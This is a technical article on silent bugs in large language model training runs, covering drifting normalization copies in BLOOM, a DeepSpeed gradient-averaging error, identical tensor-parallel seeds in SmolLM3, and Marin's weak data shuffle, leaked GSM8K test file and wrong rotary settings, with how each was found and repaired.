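Suppose this weight's gradient has been 0.2 for a long time, so m is 0.2, v is 0.04 and each update moves the weight by one full learning rate. Then an unusual batch gives a gradient of 2, which clipping cuts to 0.2. Copy A receives the clipped gradient and continues as before, but copy B receives the full 2. With common settings, copy B's new m is 90% of the old m plus 10% of the gradient, or 0.38, and its new v is 95% of the old v plus 5% of the gradient squared, or 0.238. The ratio m/√v falls from 1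 to 0.78, so copy B moves less than copy A despite receiving a larger gradient.

Copy B also keeps taking smaller steps after the batch has passed, because the large gradient decays more slowly in the average v than in m. Sixty steps later, its steps are still about a tenth too small. By the time the effect has faded, this one batch has put copy B roughly 17 normal updates behind.

The copies therefore still drift apart with Adam, but how far depends on how irregular the gradients are. They would drift much less in a run with steady gradients and steady clipping.

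### Why the loss curve showed little

During training, each rank always used its own copy of the normalization. In the notation for a split layer, one rank computed GeLU(X₁A₁) and another GeLU(X₂A₂), where X₁ and X₂ were the outputs of the two copies. X₁ and X₂ are the same when the copies are equal. If the second copy's scale for one number grows by 2%, training can shrink the matching row of A₂ by about 2% to keep the product the same. When a normalization feeds directly into a split matrix, a model with unequal copies can therefore compute exactly what some model with equal copies computes, so the drift did not reduce the model's ability to learn.

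Validation loss could not reveal the problem either, as long as the team measured it with the model split the same way. The gradient norm was unlikely to help, because it is one number for the whole model and the normalization weights are a tiny part of it. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding errors in software that trains across many chips, gives an example of a program with a silent bug whose loss and gradient-norm curves stay close to those of a correct program for many steps.

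The damage appears when someone merges the parts into one model, which has room for only one copy of each normalization weight. If the copies are 1.00 and 1.02 and the engineer averages them, the half of the matrix that had adapted to 1.00 receives input that is 1% too large, and the other half receives input that is 1% too small. Such mismatches would occur in all 70 layers.

With the bug present, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on computer code, using four tensor-parallel ranks and two data-parallel ranks. They then compared the model's loss before and after merging.

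| Steps trained | Rise in validation loss after merging | Rise in test loss after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4,000 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The 0.047 rise in test loss at 4,000 steps means the merged model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The damage grew between the two measurements. At 100 steps every three hours, BLOOM took about 8,000 steps in ten days, twice as many as the longer test. But these percentages don't apply to BLOOM, because the drift depends on the learning rate and how often clipping occurs, and a small model trained on code probably differs from BLOOM in both.

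### How the team noticed, and when

Jiang and colleagues write that BLOOM's developers were lucky to find the drift, which they came across while investigating another error. Otherwise, the unequal copies would not have become a visible problem until the team merged the model or changed how it was divided among GPUs. The team had little reason to do either during training, because its 32 spare GPUs let it replace a failed machine and keep the same layout. After a restart in that layout, each rank would normally load its own copy again, including the drift.

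The published figures agree on how long the error went unnoticed but differ on how long the repair took. The dates marked "about" below assume that the days were counted from the start of the run.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | 11 March 2022 | BigScience |
| Copies begin to separate | At the first clipped update, probably on the first day | Inferred from the code error |
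| First sign in the curves | None reported | Jiang and colleagues |
| Recognition | About 21 March, after 10 days | Jiang and colleagues, paper and slides |
| Diagnosis and fix | About 25 March, 4 days later | Jiang and colleagues, slides |
| Diagnosis and fix | After 12 days, with no stated starting point | Jiang and colleagues, introduction of the paper |
| Merging of the weights | About 30 March, 9 days after recognition | Jiang and colleagues, case study in the paper |

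If the 12 days began with the run, they ended on 23 March, but engineers were still discussing a repair on 25 March in pull request 271 (a proposed change to BigScience's code). The later date fits the slides better. The nine days may include work on the weights after the clipping code was correct, in which case the four-day and nine-day figures measure different things. The 12-day figure is harder to reconcile, because if it is counted from when engineers recognized the problem, it would end on 2 April, three days after the merging was supposedly complete.

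The bug therefore went undetected for about ten days, or 92,000 GPU-hours, roughly 9% of the run. At the run's average speed of a little over 3 billion tokens a day, the model had trained on about 33 billion tokens with the bug by then. If training continued while the team looked for the cause, that total reached about 46 billion by 25 March. Most of that training was still useful, because the model kept learning normally after the copies diverged.

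The team could have noticed the drift much earlier. Copies of the same weight should match exactly, and the team had a new checkpoint every three hours. A short program comparing the normalization weights of two ranks would probably have exposed the error on the first day. Jiang and colleagues have since tested an automatic version of this comparison on the bug.

### Making the copies equal again

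Correcting the clipping code stops it from adding to the gap but doesn't close it. In updates 2 and 4 of the small example, the code treats both copies alike, and they remain 0.020 and 0.025 apart. The team also had to make the weights equal.

The optimizer kept an FP32 version of every weight, updated that version and then converted it to BF16 for the next step. Averaging only the BF16 weights would fix them only until the next update, when the optimizer would overwrite them. The FP32 weights had to be averaged too, and Adam's running averages m and v also differed between ranks.

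A repair can avoid editing all this stored data by averaging the copies whenever the model uses them. The code in pull request 271 summed the weights across ranks at each forward pass, but it did so in place, so the result overwrote the stored weights every time the model ran. A test exposed the error.

If two copies of a weight are 1.00 and 1.02, the code should add them, divide by two and use 1.01 for the current pass. An in-place sum instead leaves 2.02 in both stored weights. The next pass turns this into 4.04, and after ten passes the weights are about a thousand times too large, unless the optimizer restores them in between. To avoid this, the code can sum temporary copies of the weights. The attempted repair did make the weights equal, so a test that checked only for equality would have passed. A test also has to check that a forward pass leaves the stored values unchanged.

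Jiang and colleagues describe the remedy as merging the weights, but it is unclear whether the team also returned to an earlier checkpoint. The error was in the code from the start, so the last checkpoint with equal copies probably dated from the first hours of the run. Restarting from there would have discarded nearly all the training since 11 March to repair 0.002% of the weights. Merging required less retraining, but each rank's matrices had adapted to their own copy of the normalization and needed some further training to adjust. Because the team made the repair in March, more than three months remained for this.

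The drift is also missing from Hugging Face's list of training difficulties, which includes hardware failures, freezes, full disks and the job scheduler's restrictions on who may stop a run. The article calls the training "surprisingly smooth". That may be a fair description of 3.5 months in which the loss never diverged permanently, but readers would not learn from it that the optimizer had been wrong for at least the first ten days.

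### A later bug in the same optimizer

At the end of April 2026, four years after BLOOM, DeepSpeed's developers corrected another error in the BF16 optimizer, this time in how gradients were averaged between ranks. When ranks process a batch in several rounds, they should add up the gradients from all rounds before the all-reduce averages the totals. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, the software averaged the totals before adding the gradients from the last round, so those gradients never entered the average.

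With ZeRO, each rank updates only its own portion of the weights and then sends the new values to the others, so the weights became equal again after each step, unlike BLOOM's normalization weights. But in the last round, only one rank's text contributed to each weight's update. The share of the gradient lost is (N − 1)/N × 1/R, where N is the number of ranks and R the number of rounds. With two ranks and four rounds, it is one eighth. With hundreds of ranks and a single round, almost all of the gradient would be lost.

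The developers noticed the bug because two settings that should have been equivalent gave different curves. They trained a model of about 64 million parameters for ten steps, with the same text and total batch size, once in 16 rounds and once in four.

| Software | Training loss, 16 rounds | Training loss, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed with the bug | 6.896 | 6.999 |
| No DeepSpeed | 6.9035 | 6.9037 |
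| DeepSpeed after the fix | 6.9057 | 6.9059 |

In the faulty version, the gradient norm at the fifth step was 17.0 with four rounds and 1.35 with 16. An engineer who saw only the run with four rounds could easily have mistaken the jump for ordinary instability and lowered the learning rate.

The same error appeared in DeepSpeed versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10, which came out long after BLOOM's 2022 run, and nothing connects it to that run. To confirm the cause, the developers printed the norm of the accumulated gradients on two ranks just before the optimizer's update. The values should have been identical, but they were 0.2206 and 0.2123. After the fix, both were 0.1942. The developers suggested making this comparison a permanent test but did not include one with the fix.

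## SmolLM3: a seeding error noticed by comparison with a smaller model

In Hugging Face's 2025 SmolLM3 run, two halves of every layer started with the same random weights when they should have differed. This was nearly the opposite of the fault in BLOOM, where weights that should have been equal drifted apart. The loss fell smoothly for two days and about 1 trillion tokens, and the team noticed the problem only because it could compare the new model's test scores with those of the older, smaller SmolLM2.

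### Early faults in storage and data loading

Before launching the run on 384 GPUs, the team compared designs and data mixtures in short trials. A trial of the full-size model (3 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens took about 42,000 steps, while the full run of 11 trillion tokens took about 4.7 million steps.

Within hours of the launch, throughput fell steeply. According to Hugging Face, three things might have changed since the trials: the software now read the full 24 terabytes of data, the configured number of steps was much larger, and some hardware might have failed under sustained load. The monitoring data showed that the fall coincided with slow disk reads. The cluster's shared storage was nearly full and had begun moving parts of the training data to slower remote storage. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own disks. A replacement machine then started without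 the data, and copying it from a neighbor took an hour and a half. Pausing the whole run for that long would have wasted 576 GPU-hours, so the engineers kept a spare machine with the data already on it.

Sharp drops in throughput continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out a few bad machines as the cause, so they looked at the number of steps. The drops were smaller in a run configured for 32,000 steps than in one configured for 3.2 million. The data loader, which feeds text to the GPUs, was building one giant index that grew with the number of steps. The trials had been too short for this to matter. Instead of repairing the loader, the team copied the one from SmolLM2, which had worked without trouble, into the new software.

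The replacement made the loss curve noisier. Hugging Face's engineers remembered an old bug in which their code had shuffled documents but not the sequences within a batch, and they found that the new loader read each document's sequences in order. A SmolLM3 training step used 576 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If many of them come from one long, badly written code file, the loss can jump even though the weights are fine. The engineers could have changed the loader to pick sequences at random, but that risked using more memory, and their GPU reservation was already running. Instead, they shuffled the stored data, which took about an hour, and relaunched the run. A shuffling fault also affected Marin's 32-billion-parameter run.

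### The comparison with SmolLM2

This time throughput was steady and the loss curve was smooth. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) transcribed a chart confirming that the speed of 14,000 tokens per second was per GPU. The first trillion tokens, or about 424,000 steps, therefore took a little over two days.

Around that point, the team compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, after the same amount of training. SmolLM3 was behind, although it should have been ahead because it had more parameters and a better data mixture. Its scores were still improving, but too slowly.

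Training loss was unsuitable for this comparison because the two models used different tokenizers. If one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and another splits it into three, the average loss per token measures different predictions. The data mixtures also differed, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Both models can, however, be tested on the same benchmark questions.

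SmolLM2 was still a rather weak reference, because the comparison could only reveal a bug that wiped out the larger model's whole advantage. Suppose a healthy 3-billion-parameter model would have led by four percentage points. A bug that lowers its score by six points puts it two points behind, and the team investigates. If the bug lowers its score by only three points, the model is still one point ahead, and the team may well carry on.

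Small gaps are also hard to measure. The team used 1,000 questions per benchmark in most of its trial evaluations. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to 2.2 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if both tend to fail on the same questions. Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise, but a deficit of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

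### Why the team suspected tensor parallelism

The team had tested its changes to the architecture and data one at a time, so it turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which split each copy of SmolLM3 across two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 fitted on one. In a reply below Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the release announcement, one of its authors explained that the model did not fit on one GPU without memory-saving measures, and that splitting it hardly affected throughput. The model has 3.08 billion parameters, according to Keras' *SmolLM3CausalLM model*. A common training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer data, or about 49 gigabytes in total. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, which must also hold the activations.

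To test the suspicion, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's architecture changes, data mixture and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

This result pointed to tensor parallelism but did not prove that the code contained a mistake, because splitting a calculation across GPUs changes the order in which they add numbers, and therefore the rounding. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* reports that, in another framework, a reward model (a model that scores answers) reached different validation losses depending on the number of tensor-parallel ranks.

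| Tensor-parallel ranks | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6035 |
| 2 | 0.6010 |
| 4 | 0.5864 |
| 8 | 0.6021 |

NVIDIA attributes these differences to how the system divides and combines calculations. Hugging Face's engineers had to investigate further, so they compared the weights of models trained with and without tensor parallelism and read the code. They found that every tensor-parallel rank used the same random seed.

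A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Before training, each rank draws random values for its own part of each weight matrix. Because the two ranks had the same seed, they drew the same values, so the two halves of a split matrix were identical.

The fix changed each GPU's seed from a fixed number, s, to s plus the GPU's position (0 or 1) in its tensor-parallel group. GPUs at the same position in different copies of the model still shared a seed, so all 192 copies started identical. With the new seeds, the loss curves and benchmark scores matched with and without tensor parallelism. This confirmed the cause much more convincingly than the first comparison had, because a gap caused by ordinary rounding differences would have remained.

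PyTorch's torchtune, a library for adapting existing models, also sets each process's seed to a base number plus its rank. But processes sometimes need the same random numbers. A GitHub review comment about metaseq, Meta's training library, describes what looks like the reverse fault, in which GPUs that shared one copy of a model received different random numbers.

The team then looked for other errors with two more runs at 3 billion parameters. One used SmolLM2's architecture and data, to test the effect of size alone, and the other used SmolLM3's. The larger SmolLM2-style model beat the original SmolLM2, and SmolLM3 beat both, as the team had expected.

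Hugging Face says it fixed the bug within a day of seeing the gap in performance. OPT-175B's engineers had much more trouble with their divergences, many of which they could not reproduce in smaller models. The seeding error did appear in a smaller model, so tests needed little compute. Hugging Face's standard trial, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. With perfect scaling, it would take about an hour and a half on 192 GPUs.

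### How equal seeds could halve a layer

Hugging Face says that the starting weights of the two ranks were correlated and that this affected convergence. The following derivation, which goes further than the team's account, suggests that the faulty model may have behaved like one about half its size.

In the notation used earlier for a feed-forward block, the first rank holds A₁ and B₁ and the second holds A₂ and B₂. The block's output is

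GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂.

If both ranks draw the same random numbers, A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂, so the output is 2 · GeLU(XA₁)B₁. The first half could produce this output alone if B₁ were doubled, so the second half is redundant. SmolLM3 uses another function instead of GeLU and has a third matrix in each block, but the same argument applies because each rank applies the function only to its own part.

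Training does not separate the halves, because both receive the same gradient. Let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, and let H = GeLU(XA₁). Because the output is a plain sum, D is the same for both ranks, and the gradients for B₁ and B₂ are both HᵀD. The gradients for A₁ and A₂ are also equal, because they depend on X, D and the current weights, which are the same for both halves. Adam therefore keeps the same running averages for both halves and changes them by the same amount, so they remain equal after every step.

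A block with one number per matrix shows the difference. Its input is 1, its output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and its activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged. The target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient.

| Case | a₁, b₁ | a₂, b₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed, at the start | 0.500, 0.400 | 0.500, 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Same seed, after one update | 0.524, 0.430 | 0.524, 0.430 | 0.451 |
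| Different seeds, at the start | 0.500, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.100 | 0.230 |
| Different seeds, after one update | 0.531, 0.439 | 0.308, 0.123 | 0.271 |

If both pairs use the same seed, the second remains a copy of the first, whereas different seeds give them different gradients and let them learn different things. The first update moves the output towards the target in either case, so a falling loss doesn't reveal the error.

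The same reasoning applies to attention, where each rank holds half of the heads (the parallel units that look up earlier tokens). The finished model's configuration allows a rough count of what would be left. Hugging Face lists a layer input of 2,048 numbers, a feed-forward width of 11,008 and 16 attention heads. A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face also gives 36 layers, 4 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

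| Part of the model | Weights | Distinct weights if the halves are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 36 layers | 0.38 billion | 0.19 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks, 36 layers | 2.43 billion | 1.22 billion |
| Token embedding | 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Total | 3.07 billion | 1.67 billion |

This count includes the full embedding because each token has its own vector. Two tokens might start with the same vector, but they occur in different places in the text and receive different gradients, so their vectors soon diverge.

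The total of 1.67 billion is very close to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion. Hugging Face's engineers wrote that the faulty model performed much like SmolLM2 and plateaued at similar points, so they expected to spend almost twice as much for the same result. The derivation would explain this well, but the match may be partly luck, because scores depend on data and architecture as well as size. SmolLM3 had better data and was still behind SmolLM2 at 1 trillion tokens, so lost capacity may not have been the whole problem. Equal halves also make a layer's initial output too large. Two identical random terms of typical size σ add up to 2σ, which is 41% more than the roughly 1.4σ from two independent ones.

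It is also uncertain whether the halves stayed exactly equal. Any small difference between the ranks' calculations would make the halves unequal, and training could then enlarge the gap, because the loss falls when the halves specialize. Dropout could cause such differences, but the finished model's configuration sets attention dropout to zero. Rounding could too, if the GPUs add numbers in a varying order, though this noise can be absent in practice. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained the same model on the same data on two different machines, more than a month apart, and got bit-for-bit identical final weights. SmolLM3's setup was much larger, so this shows only that exact equality is possible.

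The checkpoint from 1 trillion tokens could show whether the two halves of each feed-forward matrix ever separated. If subtracting one half from the other gives zero, they never did. A small but nonzero difference would mean that they had begun to specialize. The same check takes seconds before the first training step, when two independently drawn halves should already differ almost everywhere.

### Why 100-billion-token trials missed the error

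The full-size trials also used tensor parallelism, so every model compared in them had the bug. If two designs had losses of 2.40 and 2.45 without the bug, and the bug added 0.05 to each, the team would measure 2.45 and 2.50 and still pick the better design. Hugging Face says the results of these trials made sense, and as comparisons between designs they probably did.

The baseline configuration for the 1-billion-parameter trials did not use tensor parallelism, so the bug did not affect those runs. A 3-billion-parameter model with the bug could still outperform a 1-billion-parameter model without it, as expected from its larger size. The full-size architecture trials used only FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so their training differed too much from SmolLM2's for a direct comparison. Training one small model with and without tensor parallelism would have exposed the bug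 before the launch.

The bug may also have distorted the trials the team used to choose an optimizer. At 1 billion parameters, Muon, a newer optimizer, could reach a lower loss than AdamW but diverged easily. AdEMAMix, another alternative, reached a similar loss to Muon. At 3 billion parameters both diverged more often, and the team chose AdamW. It later suspected that the parallelism bug had contributed to those divergences, but it has not confirmed this. If the bug did contribute, SmolLM3 used a more conservative optimizer than it needed, even after the team fixed the seed.

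The error could have harmed the choice of data in a similar way. The team tested its data mixtures mainly on 3-billion-parameter models because a small model has less capacity for many languages and subjects. When 25% of the text was code, for example, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, and the team reduced the share. If identical seeds reduced the trial models' capacity to that of a smaller model, the trade-off between code and English may have looked worse than it was. This is speculative, and the finished model's good results suggest that any harm was modest.

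### The cost of starting again

Training compute is usually estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token. The discarded training on 1 trillion tokens therefore used about 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²², operations. The full plan required about 2 × 10²³, so the team threw away about 9% of the planned compute. At 14,000 tokens per second per GPU, the discarded training took nearly 20,000 GPU-hours.

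Hugging Face's compute table lists 46,080 GPU-hours for the restart and debugging: three days on 384 GPUs and four days on 192. That is more than a tenth of the 437,760 GPU-hours the project used for pretraining and its trials. The table does not show how much of this went to the seeding bug and how much to the earlier faults.

The bug went undetected for a little over two days after the relaunch. Tunstall, who worked on the model, also says in the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that the bug harmed the run for days. But the same error had affected the full-size trials before the launch, so the bug had been present for longer.

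The July 2025 announcement gives a training time of 24 days, which is only long enough for the final run. It does not mention the bug or the abandoned run of a trillion tokens. Hugging Face described both in its playbook in October.

### When to restart and when to repair a run

The team bases the decision on how serious a problem is and what caused it. The damage dated from the first step and, in the team's words, half the weights "weren't properly initialized." Correcting the code would not have helped the existing model, because the seed determines only the starting weights. Engineers could have added small random numbers to one half of each matrix to make the two halves differ. But about 91% of the model's weights were in the split layers, whereas BLOOM's clipping error had directly affected only 0.002%. A repaired SmolLM3 would have had to learn to use its second half after training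 on a trillion tokens without it, and nobody could have been sure it would catch up.

Finding the error early also left the team enough time to restart. Restarting at 1 trillion tokens added a little over two days to the training time. Restarting at 8 trillion would have added more than 17 days and discarded nearly three quarters of the planned compute. The team had the GPUs for roughly a month, so it would then probably have had to accept a weaker model or find more computing time.

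For most other problems, Hugging Face recommends correcting the run as it goes, and its main example is the loss spike. In many such cases, the loss recovers without help. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* shows a 13-billion-parameter trial before BLOOM in which the loss recovered quickly from many spikes, some of them huge. Recovery took longer after a spike in the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS run. In one 104-billion-parameter trial, however, the loss began to recover after a spike and then diverged, so engineers can't judge a spike by its first few steps. Going back to a checkpoint does not help for long if the cause is still there. Other runs in the same collection diverged again after every restart, each time after a little more progress.

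## Marin: errors noticed in loss curves, benchmark scores and settings

Marin, a Stanford University project, began in 2024 and went public in May 2025. Its engineers frankly describe their mistakes in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter runs. They discovered that data had been badly shuffled after the training loss jumped, and that test questions had leaked after a benchmark score came out strangely low. They also found several wrong settings, but mostly did not record what had made them look.

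### The two runs

Marin's engineers started with the best recipe they had and decided along the way what to change in the data, the settings and the model's design. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 12.75 trillion tokens in five phases. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they scaled up the same recipe, using batches of about 33.6 million tokens for most of the run.

| Phase of the 32-billion-parameter run | Steps | Tokens | Outcome |
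|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0 to 80,000 | 2.68 trillion | Kept |
| Attempts to stop loss spikes | Short runs from 80,000 | About 0.02 trillion | Discarded |
| Revised design | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.68 trillion | Kept |
| First cooldown, "Bison" | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 trillion | Discarded |
| Second cooldown, "Mantis" | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 trillion | Kept |

A cooldown is the last phase of training, in which the team lowers the learning rate and often mixes in better data. Both the shuffling fault and the leaked questions were discovered in the Bison cooldown.

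### A training loss that jumped and stayed there

Near step 190,000, when Bison had about 2,000 steps left, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there. The validation loss didn't change.

Damage to the weights would normally have raised both losses, so the change was probably in the training text. Marin's engineers had seen this pattern whenever they changed the data mixture, but this time nobody had changed it. They had already begun to suspect their shuffling method, and the jump strengthened that suspicion.

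A shuffle should give every batch a fair sample of the whole dataset. Storing a random order for a huge dataset takes a lot of memory, so Marin's software calculated the order as it went. For a dataset of N passages, it read passage number

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

at draw x, counting from zero. Here a and b are fixed whole numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor, the software reads every passage exactly once. After a restart it needs only x to continue.

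The weakness of this method is easiest to see with small numbers. Take N = 1,000, a = 3 and b = 0.

| Number of draws | Passages read | Part of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 0, 3, 6, … 498 | First half |
| 167 | 501, 504, 507, … 999 | Second half |
| 166 | 2, 5, 8, … 497 | First half |
| 167 | 500, 503, 506, … 998 | Second half |
| 167 | 1, 4, 7, … 499 | First half |
| 166 | 502, 505, 508, … 997 | Second half |

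If the first half of the file contains recipes and the second half contains court judgments, the model trains on 167 recipes in a row and then 167 judgments. The training loss shifts at each boundary even if the weights are fine. A properly shuffled batch of 50 passages would contain about 25 of each.

A very large a causes the same problem. For example, a = 997 steps backwards through the file three places at a time. With a = 501, the draws alternate between the two halves of the file (0, 501, 2, 503, 4), but a batch of 50 still comes from two narrow stretches. With a = 617, the first draws are 0, 617, 234, 851 and 468, which are well spread. How well the formula shuffles therefore depends on a. Marin describes its shuffle as somewhat unlucky but doesn't give the value it used.

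The software also sampled each dataset separately and kept its share of each batch constant. If the recipes and judgments had been separate datasets, every batch would have contained both. Marin had relied on this to protect against a poor shuffle, but it doesn't change the order within a dataset, such as a web collection sorted by site.

### The replacement shuffle

For the Mantis cooldown, Marin switched to a Feistel network, a method that cryptographers use to scramble data reversibly. It writes a passage's number in binary and splits the digits into a left half L and a right half R. One round changes the pair as follows:

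(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ F(R)).

F is a function that scrambles R using a secret or random key, and ⊕ compares two strings of digits and gives 1 wherever they differ.

For example, 6 is 0110 in binary, so L = 01 and R = 10. If F(10) = 11, the new left half is 10 and the new right half is 01 ⊕ 11 = 10, giving 1010, or 10 in decimal. The next number, 7, is 0111. If F(11) = 01, it becomes 1100, or 12 in decimal. After one round these neighbours are only two apart, but several rounds with different keys scatter them much more thoroughly.

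Two passages never get the same number, because every round is reversible: the output contains R, so one can compute F(R) and recover L. The software therefore still reads each passage once and doesn't need to store the order. SmolLM3's engineers had solved a similar problem by shuffling the stored data, which avoids the calculation but requires rewriting the files.

The jump did not recur in Mantis. Marin also found that every validation loss was lower, though it had changed the data as well as the shuffle.

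### How long the bad shuffle was in use

Marin does not give the date on which it adopted the linear shuffle, so the exposure has two possible values.

| If the shuffle came into use at | Tokens before the jump near step 190,000 | Tokens by the end of Bison |
|---|---|---|
| Step 160,000, the start of the cooldown | 1.0 trillion | 1.07 trillion |
| Step 0 | 6.4 trillion | 6.4 trillion |

The second row is more likely. Marin writes that it had "previously used" the linear method and that separate sampling had historically made up for poor shuffles. Its list of changes for Bison also doesn't include the shuffle. The linear method may go back as far as the 8-billion-parameter run, though Marin's account of that run does not mention the shuffle.

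Marin discarded Bison but kept the 160,000 steps before it. If the linear shuffle was there from step 0, the released model was trained on 5.36 trillion of its 6.44 trillion tokens in the old order. This probably did far less harm than one would expect from that number, because the model still trained on the intended text and Marin reports no similar jump before step 190,000.

It is reasonable to count this as a wrong setting, because the engineers wanted mixed batches and their step size didn't produce them. Whether it was a bug is debatable, since Marin chose the formula deliberately because it takes little compute, and the software calculated it correctly. The engineers could have found the problem before training by printing the positions from which the first few batches drew their passages.

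### Leaked test questions that lowered a score

The Bison model did well on most benchmarks but scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The weakest of the other models in Marin's comparison, OLMo 2 32B, scored 76.4%, and even Marin's own 8-billion-parameter model had reached 61.3%. Chance can't explain the 22-point gap with OLMo 2, because the test has 1,319 problems and the standard error of a score near 55% is about 1.4 points.

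The engineers had used the default prompt of LM Eval Harness, a common testing program. When they tried the prompt format of OLMES, a testing standard, the score looked much more reasonable. If a model can do arithmetic, its score should not depend so heavily on the prompt format, so they investigated further.

The cause was a file named test.json, which contained GSM8K test questions and came with Dolmino, a data collection created for OLMo 2. Marin had already corrected its preprocessing code to leave this file out, but the cluster still held a copy of the dataset processed before the correction, and the Bison run read that copy. Checking the code alone would not have revealed the problem. Marin says it has since added checks to prevent this. One possible check is to store a fingerprint of the preprocessing code with each processed dataset and rebuild the dataset when the current code no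 longer matches the fingerprint.

Marin's model lost points on a test whose questions had leaked into its training data, because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Leaked questions normally raise a score, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that larger models gain more from the same number of copies of a leaked mathematics test.

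GSM8K's original solutions contain calculator tags, which repeat a sum inside double brackets, as in "12/4 = <<12/4=3>>3". The default prompt contains these tags, but the solutions in Dolmino's version don't. A model that has learned "12/4 = 3" from Dolmino gives a high probability to a 3 after the equals sign and a very low one to the opening bracket. If the bracket's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises from 0.7 to 6.9. Marin found that the model had come to give the tags a much lower probability, and that it answered the same questions much better without them.

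Marin says only that the surprise seemed to cause the poor results. OLMo 2 supports this explanation to some extent, since its developers also trained on Dolmino and the model still scored 76.4% with the default prompt. Practice in the untagged format therefore probably isn't enough to cause such a drop. But the Bison model also scored only 10.4% on MATH, a harder test that Marin has no reason to think had leaked, so some of the gap on GSM8K may reflect weak mathematics.

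The better score in the OLMES format is also unreliable, because that format matches the leaked copies and the model may have memorized some of the answers.

The leak amounted to about half a million tokens, or one in every two million tokens in the cooldown, assuming that each of the 1,319 problems takes about 200 tokens and that the model saw each one twice (Marin gave Dolmino's mathematics double weight). A leak that small would not show in the loss curve. If the formats had matched, the score would have gone up, and a team is much less likely to investigate a higher score.

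The 8-billion-parameter model may be an example of this. Its final cooldown also included GSM8K material from Dolmino, at ten times the normal weight, and Marin does not specify whether that material included test.json. The model scored 61.3%, between Llama 3.1 8B (56.8%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.6%), so nobody had reason to check.

### What the second cooldown repaired

Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole cooldown. The optimizer's schedule stayed the same, but the data and the shuffle changed.

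| Benchmark | Bison | Mantis | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| WSC (resolving pronouns) | 82.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

The model's GSM8K score rose 14 points after Marin removed the leak, but the new mixture also contained much more mathematical text. Dolmino's mathematics had made up about 1% of the Bison mixture. Marin replaced it with MegaMath, a larger collection that made up about 12% of the new one. It cut FineMath, another mathematics dataset, from 4.3% to 2.7%, so the total share of mathematics from these sources rose from about 5% to 15%. The extra mathematical text could account for much of the gain on GSM8K and for the gain on MATH, where no leak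 was suspected.

The educational Python code that Marin added at about step 174,000 likely explains the programming score. The better shuffle may have improved every score. To separate these effects, the team would have had to repeat Bison twice, once with only test.json removed and once with only the shuffle changed. Marin had good reason not to do this, since each repetition would have required training on another trillion tokens.

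The discarded cooldown, Bison, used about 2 × 10²³ operations, as much as Hugging Face planned for the entire SmolLM3 run. Marin trained on 1,024 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, so Bison took at least eight days and probably more than two weeks. Restarting still took fairly little compute relative to the whole run, because discarding the last sixth removed both faults that mattered.

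### Settings that nobody had checked

The 8-billion-parameter model was supposed to use the same settings as Llama 3.1 8B. For the first 2.7 trillion tokens, it used Llama 2's rotary-embedding settings instead.

Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in each attention head's query and key vectors. Pair i turns by the angle m·B^(−2i/d), where m is the token's position, d is the number of entries in the vector (128 in this model) and B is a fixed base. The match between a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart their tokens are. Llama 2 uses B = 10,000 and Llama 3 uses B = 500,000. For the middle pair, i = 32, the rotations of two tokens 100 positions apart differ by 57 degrees with the Llama 2 base and 8 degrees with the Llama 3 base.

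The mistake had no obvious effect on the loss because Marin trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, the length for which Meta had designed Llama 2, and the older base works well at that length. The larger base helps mainly with longer texts.

One of Marin's engineers reports that he noticed the mistake when the team moved the run to a larger machine, after about 640,000 steps, or 21% of the run. He does not say what made him look, though such a move usually gives people a reason to reread the configuration.

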